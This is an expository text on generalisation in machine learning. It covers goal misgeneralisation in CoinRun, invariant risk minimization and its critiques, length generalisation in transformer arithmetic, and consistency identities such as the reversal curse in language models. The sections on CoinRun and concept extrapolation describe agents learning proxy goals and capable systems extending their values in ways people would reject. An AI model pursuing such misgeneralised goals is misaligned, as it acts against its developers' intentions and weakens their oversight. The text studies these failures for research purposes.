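An agent that ignores the coin obeys the identity f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ are views of a level that differ only in the coin's position. The target function does not obey it, because the best route depends on where the coin is. However, the coin never moved in training, so the agent lost no points by obeying the identity.

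### Why the training record cannot settle the goal

Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward on every training level, so more levels of the same kind would not distinguish the two goals.

"Go right" and "go to the wall" also fit the training data. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these two by letting agents pass through the end wall. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, produced its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same data.

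When the training data fit several goals, which one an agent learns depends on its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training made colour matter more than shape. They expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or come up more often. In another game, the agent earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one in testing, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, though half were useless.

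A little variation in training can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to pursue coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was placed within a region around the top right corner, agents kept relying on the location until that region was quite large. Adding such variation also requires the developer to know which coincidence to break.

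### Comparing environments

Sometimes the developer does not know which relations are coincidences, but has data from several sources in which the coincidences vary in strength. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose using this variation to find the relations that last. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. If the developer keeps the two collections separate, they can see that the relation between grass and cows varies, while the relation between a cow's shape and its label does not. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that developers usually lose this information by shuffling their data.

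One of their examples has three variables:

X₁ = noise of variance s,  Y = X₁ + noise of variance s,  X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1.

The task is to predict Y from X₁, which causes it, and X₂, which is one of its effects. The variance of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best linear prediction from both variables is 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ in the first environment and 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂ in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ in both. Plain training, which minimises the average loss on the pooled data, relies almost entirely on X₂, because using both variables gives a squared error of about 0.9 in the first environment, compared with 10 for X₁ alone. If something else sets X₂ to 1,000 in a new environment, plain training's rule predicts that Y is above 900, while the rule Y ≈ X₁ works as well as before.

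Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to find the second rule automatically. It splits the learned function into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a predictor w, which turns them into an output. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, IRM minimises

Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best predictor for Φ in every training environment.

For squared error, the condition means that inputs with the same features Φ(x) have the same average Y in every environment where those features occur.

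The condition is hard to enforce because checking it requires a separate minimisation for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

If multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of that environment's loss at a multiplier of 1 is not zero, so the penalty is positive.

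In the three-variable example, let the prediction be aX₁ + bX₂. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope in an environment is

s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b².

This is zero at both s = 10 and s = 20 only if the bracket and b² are both zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. Setting a = 0 means always predicting zero, which has the higher loss, so two environments are enough here to leave only Y ≈ X₁.

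### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on handwritten digits. The label was 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they flipped it at random a quarter of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A rule based on colour is therefore right an average of 85% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test, while the best rule based on the digit is right 75% of the time in all three environments.

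| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using only the digit | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 came close to the network trained without colour, but the experiment favoured IRMv1 in two ways. First, the random flips made colour a better clue than the digit in training, so a network could do better in plain training by relying on colour. Second, the original experiment chose IRMv1's settings partly by their accuracy in the test environment, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* When they drew settings at random and used squared error, IRMv1 generally still had a much lower test loss than plain training. But choosing among those runs by their training results would have selected a network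 with a higher test loss than always predicting zero.

### The causal assumption

IRM can work only if the relation it keeps also holds in new environments. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that all environments share one causal system. A new environment may change how any of the inputs arise, but the average of Y given its direct causes must stay the same, and the noise in Y must stay within limits. In the example above, a new environment may set X₂ to 1,000, but Y must still equal X₁ on average. Under this assumption, a predictor is invariant across all possible environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y. Such a predictor also has the lowest possible worst-case error.

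This assumption supplies the truth premise. Comparing environments can reveal that a relation varies, but it cannot prove that a stable one will last. Kamath and colleagues examine when a relation that holds in the training environments will also hold in the others. Suppose that a number θ between 0 and 1 describes each environment. If the probabilities of the data are only known to change continuously with θ, a relation can hold for every θ below ¼ and fail beyond it. If they are analytic functions of θ, and the inputs and outputs have finitely many possible values, then almost any two environments are enough to identify the relations that hold for every θ. Much as in analytic continuation, this works because the difference between two environments, for an unstable relation, is an analytic function that is not always zero, so a randomly chosen pair will almost surely reveal the instability.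 But as with the gamma function, it cannot be established from data at a few values of θ that the dependence is analytic.

### How many environments are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that enough sufficiently varied environments identify the stable relation in linear problems, and they hoped that two would often do. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show how a coincidence can survive the comparison. As a small illustration, suppose that photographs of cows and camels have two background features, greenness and brightness, with the same random variation everywhere. Their averages are:

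| Environment | Cows: greenness, brightness | Camels: greenness, brightness | Sum for cows | Sum for camels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | −1, −2 | 3 | −3 |
| Second | 2, 1 | −2, −1 | 3 | −3 |
| New | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | −2 | 2 |

Each feature is unstable, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both training environments. IRM therefore does not exclude the sum, and using it lowers the training loss. In the new environment, the sum predicts the wrong animal.

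Finding such a combination means solving one equation for each environment, with one unknown for each unstable feature. For linear problems with Gaussian features, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM finds the best stable predictor if the training environments outnumber the unstable features. Otherwise, its optimal solution uses some of those features. Photographs may have hundreds of unstable features, but few datasets come from hundreds of separately labelled sources.

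In nonlinear problems, the count no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training environments and adds the unstable ones everywhere else. It resembles Goodman's "grue", with distance from the training environments in place of time. With 1,000 unstable features, the fraction of training inputs that would expose it can be as small as e⁻¹²⁵, so no real dataset would contain one and IRMv1's penalty is negligible. In a sufficiently distant environment, the classifier uses the unstable features on almost every input, and if their relation to the label has reversed there, it can be wrong about 97.5% of the time. The theorem shows that the penalty does not exclude such a classifier, but not that training would find it.

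### Failures of the practical penalty

Kamath and colleagues found a problem with IRMv1 that extra environments do not solve. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. The digit bit matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The colour bit matches the label 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time in the test environment. The table gives half the average squared error.

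| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, relies on colour even more than plain training does. Exact IRM requires the average label to match the prediction for each value of the prediction, and only two predictors satisfy this: the one that uses the digit alone and the one that always gives zero. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions together would help, so errors at different values can cancel. At least two more predictors pass this weaker test, and one of them has a lower training loss than the digit-only predictor. Adding any number of environments in which colour matches the label more than 72% of the time does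 not change which predictor IRMv1 chooses.

All three trained predictors choose the same label for every input, so they are equally accurate, but they differ in confidence when digit and colour disagree. The effect was milder in real networks, where IRMv1 and plain training had about the same test loss on coloured images with these frequencies.

Sampling error is another problem, because averages in finite datasets never match exactly. When Kamath and colleagues changed the frequencies in three environments by at most half a percentage point, the strict form of the practical method could only predict zero. A moderate penalty avoids this, but nobody had a principled way to choose its strength.

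Exact IRM can also choose badly between two lasting relations. In another of their examples, two features each have a stable relation to the label. The loss is always 0.47 using the first feature and 0.47 + 0.09θ using the second, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative throughout training, IRM chooses the second feature, which has the higher loss wherever θ is positive.

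### Benchmarks with natural images

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared plain training with eight methods designed for new environments, including IRM. Its benchmark, DomainBed, combined seven image collections. In one, a network might train on photographs, cartoons and paintings and then have to recognise sketches. The study trained 45,900 networks, counting repetitions and different settings. No method beat plain training's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

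Results also depended heavily on how one chooses a method's settings. A developer can choose them by using held-out examples from the training environments or by leaving out each training environment in turn. A third option, using data from the test environment, is not available in practice.

| Data for choosing settings | Plain training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits | Plain training, all seven | IRM, all seven |
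|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| A left-out training environment | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| The test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage on the coloured digits only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the test environment to choose its settings. Choosing settings on held-out training examples favours models that rely on colour, because colour predicts the label well in those examples. The figures for coloured digits are averages over three tests, each leaving a different environment out of training.

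IRM may have had little to correct in the other six collections. When people label photographs by looking at them, the picture nearly determines the label, and the rule from picture to label is the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues expected plain training to do well in such cases. They saw more room for IRM to help when the label comes from another source, such as when a system must predict a biopsy result from an X-ray.

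Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave open the possibility that some method can beat plain training, and they doubt whether some of their tests are reasonable. They ask, for example, why a network that has seen only realistic pictures should recognise cartoons. Their experiments date from 2020 and mostly used a medium-sized network, ResNet-50. A large model trained on the open web has probably seen many cartoons and sketches, so a high score on these collections would be poor evidence that it can tell lasting relations from coincidences.

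### Repairs and a proof of optimality

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace IRMv1's failures to the form of its condition, which for squared error requires the average of f² to equal the average of f·Y in each environment. Both averages can change between environments, so the condition does not require anything to stay the same. Their alternative, MRI, reverses the roles of prediction and label by requiring the average prediction for inputs with a given label to be equal in all environments. The practical version requires the average of f·Y to be equal across environments. This condition is linear in f, which removes IRMv1's extra solutions in linear problems. MRI then discards every unstable feature if the environments outnumber those features, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found for IRM.

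Huh and Baidya tested IRMv1 and MRI on images that combined a coarse wave pattern with a stable relation to the label and a fine one with an unstable relation. Test accuracy was 50% with plain training, 52% with IRMv1 and 85% with MRI, compared with 86% for a network trained with the coincidence removed. A better optimisation method raised IRMv1's accuracy to 77%. On the original coloured digits, the same method raised it from 23% to 66%, about level with MRI, so optimisation accounts for part of IRMv1's poor record.

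MRI requires a stronger assumption than IRM, namely that the labels and the stable features have the same distribution in every environment. The three-variable example violates this assumption because the variances of X₁ and Y change. In that example, the average of f·Y is s(a + 2b), which is the same at s = 10 and s = 20 only if a = −2b. MRI would therefore reject the correct rule, a = 1 and b = 0. Neither method clearly improved on plain training in two of the DomainBed collections, whose environments have little overlap.

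Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that exact IRM, the original objective, minimises the worst-case loss over all environments in which the label has a fixed relation to one group of features and any relation to the rest. The proof does not assume linear relations or Gaussian data. Its main conditions are that every relation that is stable in training is stable in all these environments, and that the training environments together cover every possible value of the stable features.

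These two conditions correspond to the truth and connection premises. Toyota and Fukumizu note that nobody has yet determined which training environments would satisfy the first condition in their general setting. The proof also assumes an exact solution to the full problem, so it does not apply to IRMv1.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) suggests that a system should not always discard unstable features, because they can be useful once it has worked out how they relate to the label in the new environment. It can do this without true labels by using predictions from the stable features as rough labels. In the coloured-digits test, a guess based on the digit is right 75% of the time, and colour matches the label 10% of the time. If errors in the digit and the colour are independent for a given label, colour agrees with the guess in only 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30% of cases,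 which shows that the relation between colour and label has reversed. Reversing how the system interprets colour would then give 90% accuracy.

### Keeping rival readings of a goal

These methods mostly try to select the right relation before the system receives new inputs. Concept extrapolation, an approach associated with the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, postpones that choice. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) defines the approach as extending a concept beyond the setting where the system learned it. This is needed when features that occurred together in training no longer occur together, which the paper calls model splintering. If the concept is a goal, a preference or a reward, the paper calls the process value extrapolation.

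In CoinRun, the system would keep two readings of its goal, "get the coin" and "reach the end", which agree on every training level. When a coin appears halfway along a level, the two readings lead to different actions, and the system can detect this without receiving any reward. It could then ask a person which reading is right or, if the game allows, collect the coin and carry on to the end. *CoinRun* presents an agent based on concept extrapolation as a solution that uses no reward information from the new levels.

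Supporters of using this approach in AI alignment argue that powerful systems will face situations no person has met, so no set of examples can cover them all. A system that extends a factual concept wrongly can correct it when its predictions fail, but there is no such test for values. A system could therefore become very capable while extending its goals in ways that people would reject. Supporters want a system's goals to include a method for extending values from early on, because a system that only later works out what people would have wanted may have no reason to act on it.

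Success in CoinRun is limited evidence for this programme, because the game has an obvious pair of readings and a known answer. A system can detect disagreement only among the readings it has kept. If it keeps "go right" and "go to the wall" but not "get the coin", it may run past the coin without detecting a problem. Keeping more readings makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but also causes more false alarms, since some odd pair will disagree in almost any new level, such as "get the coin" and "get the coin if the sky is blue".

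Choosing between the readings also requires information that the original training data do not contain. A rule such as "satisfy both readings if possible" is an inductive bias, and it may fail when the readings conflict. *Concept Extrapolation* describes continued retraining on new data as essential, so applying the method once would not be enough. The ability to choose the right reading would probably also help a system extend factual concepts, which would make it more capable whether or not its values were right.

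People can help only if they know what the system should do. The designer of a video game can say at once whether the agent should go for the coin. In a situation that nobody has considered, people may disagree, and there may be no earlier intention for the system to recover.

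## Longer inputs: arithmetic and rules that repeat

Every pair of numbers has a known correct sum, so it is clear what a system should output for numbers longer than those in its training data. The system only has to apply the same rule to more digits. Researchers use the term "length generalisation" for success on these longer inputs.

To add 47 and 85, start with 7 + 5 = 12, write 2 and carry 1. Then 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1. The hundreds column contains only the carry, and the sum is 132. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the digits in column j and cⱼ is the carry into it, then every column follows the same rule:

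- the digit to write is the remainder when aⱼ + bⱼ + cⱼ is divided by 10;
- the next carry cⱼ₊₁ is 1 if aⱼ + bⱼ + cⱼ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.

The rule does not depend on j. It has 200 cases, because each of the two digits has ten possible values and the carry has two, and the sums of two-digit numbers include all of them. But those sums don't show that the same rule applies to columns further to the left.

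### Invariance and equivariance in addition

Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, separate two symmetries. The addition of single digits is invariant, because the same operation serves every column. Addition as a whole is equivariant, because adding x to one of the numbers adds x to the sum:

(x + y) + z = x + (y + z).

A carrying scheme has to preserve this equation and reproduce ordinary counting. Dropping the carries would preserve the equation, but then 9 + 1 would be 0.

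Schemes other than carrying 1 also work. In base 3, one can carry 2 instead if the symbols 1 and 2 swap meanings, so that counting runs 0, 2, 1, 20, 22, 21 and so on. Other schemes carry different values for different pairs of digits, and some of these fail for longer numbers. One base-4 scheme satisfies (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) for all two-digit numbers but fails with three digits, where (001 + 002) + 003 gives 322 and 001 + (002 + 003) gives 022.

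Dawes and colleagues trained a separate small recurrent network on each scheme in bases 3 to 5, using all pairs of three-digit numbers. A recurrent network reads its input step by step, using the same weights each time and passing a short list of numbers forward as memory. On schemes that always carry the same value, the networks were almost perfect on six-digit numbers and still accurate on ten-digit ones. Across all the schemes, the best six-digit accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of number triples that satisfy the equation above, and a correlation of −0.87 with a measure of how intricate the table of carries is. The two measures sort the schemes into much the same groups, so the correlations do not show which one matters.

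The set-up made the task much easier for the networks. They received one column of aligned digits at a time, starting with the lowest place, and were built to use the same weights for every column. Dawes and colleagues note that the usual written order, with one number given in full before the other, is far harder to learn.

### How a transformer represents position

A transformer does not work through the columns in turn. Each of its attention heads computes a score between the current position and every earlier one, then draws information mainly from the positions with high scores. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, write the score between positions i and j as

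(a term for the content) + φ(i)ᵀWφ(j),

where φ(i) is a list of numbers that represents position i, and W is a learned matrix.

In a learned absolute encoding, each position has its own φ(i), which training adjusts. If the training inputs have at most 20 symbols, training never adjusts φ(21), and the learned values of φ(1) to φ(20) don't determine what it should be. Han and colleagues prove that if the unseen positions have random values, a head that must find one particular unseen position among several does no better than chance. Some systems reuse the last trained value for all later positions, but then the head cannot distinguish them.

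In a relative encoding, the positional part of the score depends only on the distance i − j. Call it κ(i − j). For any shift s,

κ((i + s) − (j + s)) = κ(i − j),

so the encoding imposes a shift symmetry. A head that has learned to look one symbol back near the start of a text will do the same at position 1,000. RoPE, a common relative encoding, rotates the internal vectors by an angle proportional to their position, so that only the difference in angle affects the score. ALiBi, another one, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance.

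Shift symmetry is not enough for addition. In 49+07=056, the last digit of the answer depends on the 9 seven characters before it and the 7 four characters before it. With one more column, 049+007=0056, those distances become nine and five. A shift never changes a distance, so shift symmetry does not connect the lookup in the longer sum to the one in the shorter sum. The connection premise therefore fails here, even if the learning premise holds exactly.

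### Predicting which encoding suits which task

Han and colleagues predict success on longer inputs before training any transformer. They fit the positional scores of a single attention head so that the highest score is in the right place at the training length. Then they extend the same scores to a longer input and measure the share of new positions at which the highest score is still in the right place.

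For relative encodings, they prove when this share approaches 100%. The distance to the target must settle on one value for nearly all new positions, and the encoding must be able to give that distance the highest score. Copying the first half of a text into the second half fails the first condition, because the head must look back 10 symbols in a text of 20 and 30 in a text of 60. The theorem covers only scores with a single highest point. It excludes, for example, a score that keeps rising with distance, which would select the first symbol of a text of any length.

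They then trained small transformers on texts of up to 20 symbols and tested them on texts of 30 to 80. These are some results at length 60 for one layer with one head:

| Encoding | Where the head must look | Predicted share | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | five symbols back | 100% | 100% |
| RoPE | one symbol back | 100% | 87% |
| RoPE | half the text back | 0% | 10% |
| Learned absolute | first symbol | 100% | 100% |
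| Learned absolute | one symbol back | 0% | 8% |
| ALiBi | one symbol back | 0% | 18% |

ALiBi fails because its penalty changes linearly with distance, so the highest score is always at one end of the range and never exactly one symbol back.

Of 35 combinations of encoding and task, six generalised, and the prediction separated them from the other 29 without error. A simple rule of thumb (relative encodings for fixed distances, absolute ones for fixed positions) did about as well, so the theory is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. It also describes only the simplest case. With two layers and four heads, ALiBi reached 100% at looking one symbol back, probably by using the content of the text. The main theorem does not cover addition, because the answer depends on the digits themselves as well as on where to look.

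### How training on two digits fails on three

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a very small transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which cover all 200 cases of the column rule. With a learned absolute encoding, the model got 92% of these sums right, but only 0.08% when each number had an extra leading zero. Encodings that mark place value, simplified from published ones, raised per-character accuracy from 20% to between 33% and 36%, but almost no whole answers were correct. After training on both layouts, the model got 44% of sums right in the longer layout, but its accuracy in the original layout fell to 59%.

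The model had another problem with genuine three-digit sums. When two two-digit numbers are added, the hundreds digit always equals the carry, which is 0 or 1. "Write the carry" therefore fits the training data as well as "add the hundreds digits and the carry", and the model's outputs followed the first rule. As with the coin at the end of the level, the training data did not favour the rule that people had in mind.

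Shintani added examples aimed at each problem in turn and compared the results with a control. The last three rows of the table give results for the hardest test, sums of three-digit numbers that carry into the thousands.

| Problem | Added examples | Control | With added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar layout | Two-digit sums written with three digits | 0.08% | 44% |
| Hundreds digit treated as a carry | Sums that distinguish the digit from the carry | 1.2% | 2.5% |
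| Right upper digits joined to wrong lower ones | Lower digits taught together with the right upper ones | 39% | 59% |
| Wrong tens digit | Sums that correct the direction of the error | 66% | 82% |

Each row is a separate experiment, and the last uses a larger network, so the controls do not build on the scores in the rows above. The second repair looks weak because it mostly fixed the upper digits. On sums without a carry into the hundreds, the share of answers with the top two digits right rose from almost zero to 69%, but only 5% of those answers also had both lower digits right.

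The controls in the last three rows received the same amount of extra data, so the gains come from what the added examples contained. Those examples supplied information about longer sums that the original training set lacked, so the final 82% is not length generalisation from two digits.

### Learning length from a related task

The missing information can come from a different task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers with RoPE to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the lowest place first. Models trained only on this task failed soon after 16 digits. The researchers then trained models on the same addition task together with two related tasks that used up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking where the carries occur. In the best runs, these models could add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Training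 on subtraction with up to 32 digits also helped.

Longer inputs alone did not produce the effect, since addition did not extend to longer inputs when the extra task was to copy the first of the two numbers. The same kind of transfer occurred outside arithmetic, for example when models learned to trace a search through mazes of up to 32 nodes while learning to find shortest paths in mazes of up to 64.

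The related tasks had trained these models on positions 17 to 32, so the models needed only to combine a known operation with known positions, much as Perin and Deny's networks had to combine a known digit with a known rotation. The results were also unstable. When Cai and colleagues changed only the initial weights, some of the five runs extended far less than others. Transfer was best when the training lengths of the two tasks differed by no more than a factor of two.

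Pretraining on ordinary text had a similar effect. Cai and colleagues trained copies of a small language model, SmolLM-360M, from different points in its pretraining on addition. Copies from later in pretraining generalised to longer numbers, although the model could not do reversed addition before this training.

### How long the training examples must be

Earlier theory had shown that, for certain tasks, training on inputs up to some finite length is enough for a transformer to handle every longer input, but not how large that length is. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives the first estimates, for idealised transformers in which the effects of position either repeat with a fixed period or reach back only a fixed distance.

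Let f be the learned transformer and g the target, which must also be a transformer of this kind. For any long input x, the proof constructs a short input z that both functions treat in nearly the same way. If training has made f and g agree on short inputs, then

f(x) ≈ f(z) ≈ g(z) ≈ g(x).

Suppose the output is the share of 1s in a string. Then a string of a million symbols with 700,000 ones has the same output as 1111111000. The first and last steps of the chain are the learning and truth premises, which follow from the theorem's assumptions about f and g. The middle step is the connection premise.

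For one layer, a sufficient training length is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε².

Here p is the number of bits of numerical precision, γ the smallest gap between different attention scores, L a measure of the size of the weights, Δ the period, |Σ| the number of different symbols, τ the distance over which local position matters, and ε the permitted error. With 16 bits of precision and a gap of ½, the first expression is 2³², or about 4.3 billion symbols. Doubling the period multiplies the second expression by 128. These are worst-case guarantees, and real models may need far less. Izzo and colleagues also prove a bound for two-layer models, which grows exponentially with the size of some first-layer weights.

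In their experiments on simple tasks, the error levelled off as the test inputs grew, at a lower value after training on longer inputs. The error was higher for tasks with longer periods, as expected from the theory. But these tasks depend on proportions, which hardly change when one symbol in a thousand does. In an addition problem, changing one digit can change every digit of the answer. For example, 99,999 + 0 is 99,999, but 99,999 + 1 is 100,000.

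### Testing the theories

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) checked seven general theories of what transformers can do against what small transformers learned. They trained models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256, using three model sizes, nine ways of encoding position (including none) and five runs of each combination. They counted a task as solved if at least one trained model scored 90% or more at every input size, after a correction for guessing where appropriate.

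Transformers could tell whether at least half of a string's bits were 1, but not whether the number of 1s was odd, and they failed to add binary numbers. The best positional encoding depended on the task. Relative encodings worked for finding what followed the last occurrence of a symbol, but transformers learned to track brackets nested to any depth only without a positional encoding, and then in just one of five runs.

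The most successful theory, C-RASP, matched 13 of 16 outcomes. It models a transformer as a program that can move information between positions only by counting how many earlier positions meet a condition. It correctly classed binary addition as hard. It also wrongly classed as hard the task of finding what followed a symbol's last occurrence, because C-RASP programs cannot look up a position by its content. Four of the other theories matched only 8 outcomes each, mostly because they classed too many tasks as easy.

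A correct prediction that a model will fail on longer inputs can still be wrong about why. On the odd-or-even task with eight bits, the models got only 50% to 59% of their training examples right, so they had failed to learn the task even before they were tested on longer inputs. For addition, Altabaa and colleagues found that models also failed at larger sizes when they were trained and tested at the same size, but that they did better with more data and varied widely between runs. This suggests that the architecture can represent addition but often does not learn it in training. Other researchers have had more success with positional encodings designed for addition.

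### Small errors over many steps

A system can use the right rule at every position and still fail on long inputs because it occasionally makes a mistake in carrying it out. If each step is correct with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, the probability that all n steps are correct is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. To get 1,000 steps right 90% of the time, the error rate per step must fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500.

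If errors are not independent, the same average error rate can produce very different results for 1,000 steps. The share of fully correct answers could be as high as 99.9%, if all the errors fall in the same few sums, or as low as zero, if every sum contains exactly one. For 100 steps, the share is at least 90%.

A wrong carry can also cause errors further left. It always makes the next digit wrong, but it changes the following carry only if the two digits in that column add up to 9, which happens in one column in ten for random numbers. In 99,999 + 1, every column after the rightmost adds up to 9, so missing the first carry makes every digit to its left wrong. A test on random numbers contains few such chains and can miss this weakness.

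These figures hold only if accuracy per step stays the same on longer inputs. In Shintani's experiment it fell, so compounding the per-step accuracy from short sums would have greatly overestimated accuracy on longer ones.

### Language models on long sums

Altabaa and colleagues also tested pretrained language models, which had no calculator and could not run code. With reasoning switched off, none of the four models they tested on binary addition reached 90% accuracy on 128-bit numbers, which have up to 39 decimal digits. GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning solved most of the other tasks at size 128, but not addition. It ran out of its text allowance on 3% to 25% of the addition problems, depending on the format, and these counted as errors. Excluding them raised its accuracy at intermediate sizes, but it still did not solve addition at size 128. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its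 scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

Writing out intermediate steps lets a model handle one column at a time, which is closer to the format that worked for the recurrent networks. It also adds more steps where the model can make a mistake.

A model that can run code doesn't have to do the carrying itself, because an ordinary program can add whole numbers of any practical length exactly. The model only has to copy the numbers into the program and the answer back out, though it can make mistakes there too. If it copies each digit correctly with probability 0.9999, independently of the others, it enters two 1,000-digit numbers without a mistake about 82% of the time.

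## Language models: the same answer to equivalent questions

Unlike addition problems, most questions people ask language models have no fixed procedure for finding the correct answer, and nobody can list the right answer to every possible wording. But people often know how the answers to two questions must be related. These relations are identities that a model's answers should satisfy, even on unfamiliar questions.

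### Four identities

Write f(x) for a model's answer to a question x, and p(A) for the probability it gives to a claim A. One might want the following to hold:

- f(x′) = f(x) if x′ is a paraphrase of x;
- f(x) stays the same when the user adds "I think the answer is B";
- p(A) + p(not A) = 1;
- a model that accepts "A is B" also accepts "B is A".

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) write such requirements in a common form, in which a relation S should hold between the outputs whenever a relation R holds between the inputs. The model scores 0 if it meets this condition and −1 otherwise. For the second identity, R is "the same question with a different stated preference" and S is "the same answer".

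The paraphrase identity is true by definition, since a paraphrase has the same meaning as the original. Deciding whether a rewording is a paraphrase is harder. "How many people live in Paris?" has a much smaller answer than "How many people live in the Paris area?", and a series of small rewordings can end in a different question.

The negation identity is a law of probability, so it is exact for any claim that is either true or false, but it applies only to a claim and its full negation. "Milan is the capital of Italy" and "Naples is the capital of Italy" contradict each other, but both are false. The formula that Pres and colleagues give for factual consistency requires contradictory answers to contradictory claims, so a model that correctly rejected both would violate it. Their explanation in words correctly requires only that a model reject one claim if it accepts the other.

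Averaging can impose the negation identity, as it can for the quarter-turns of a picture. If a model gives a claim probability 0.7 and its negation 0.6, the corrected probability of the claim is ½(0.7 + 1 − 0.6) = 0.55, and that of its negation is 0.45. The two now sum to one, but if the claim is true, lowering its probability from 0.7 to 0.55 has made that answer less accurate.

"A is B" implies "B is A" only when "is" means "is the same as". If Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, then Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. But "a salmon is a fish" does not imply "a fish is a salmon".

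The identity about the user's beliefs is usually true, but it has an important exception. The correct answer to a factual question does not depend on what the user thinks, unless the question is about the user. The best guess of a model that is unsure can depend on it, because the user's belief may be evidence. Suppose a question has two options and the model gives A 60% and B 40%. A user who is right about such questions 80% of the time says B. If the user's errors are unrelated to the model's, the probability of B becomes

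0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73%,

so the model should switch to B. In this example, switching is worthwhile whenever the user is right more than 60% of the time. If the model were 99% sure of A, the user would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

### The reversal failure

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often failed to learn the fourth identity even where it is true. They trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", where A was a name and B a description. When they gave a model the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more probable than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people, naming a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but naming the celebrity, given the parent, only 33% of the time.

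The invented facts are the cleaner test, because the web contains far more text about celebrities than about their parents. Of the three premises, the learning premise failed, since the identity was true and the model was right in the forward direction. A likely reason is that a language model learns by predicting the next word. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but no term in the loss directly rewards a higher probability of A after B. Models could reverse a statement when it appeared in the prompt rather than in the training data.

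Later work reduced the failure mainly by changing the training data. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reverse order, keeping names intact. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) had a model write out what followed from its training documents, including reversals, and added these inferences to the training data. Both methods are forms of data augmentation that show the model the missing direction. The original figures describe models from 2023 and are weak evidence about those of late 2026, but Pres and colleagues count incomplete logical generalisation among the persistent faults of language models.

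### Training a model to match its own answers

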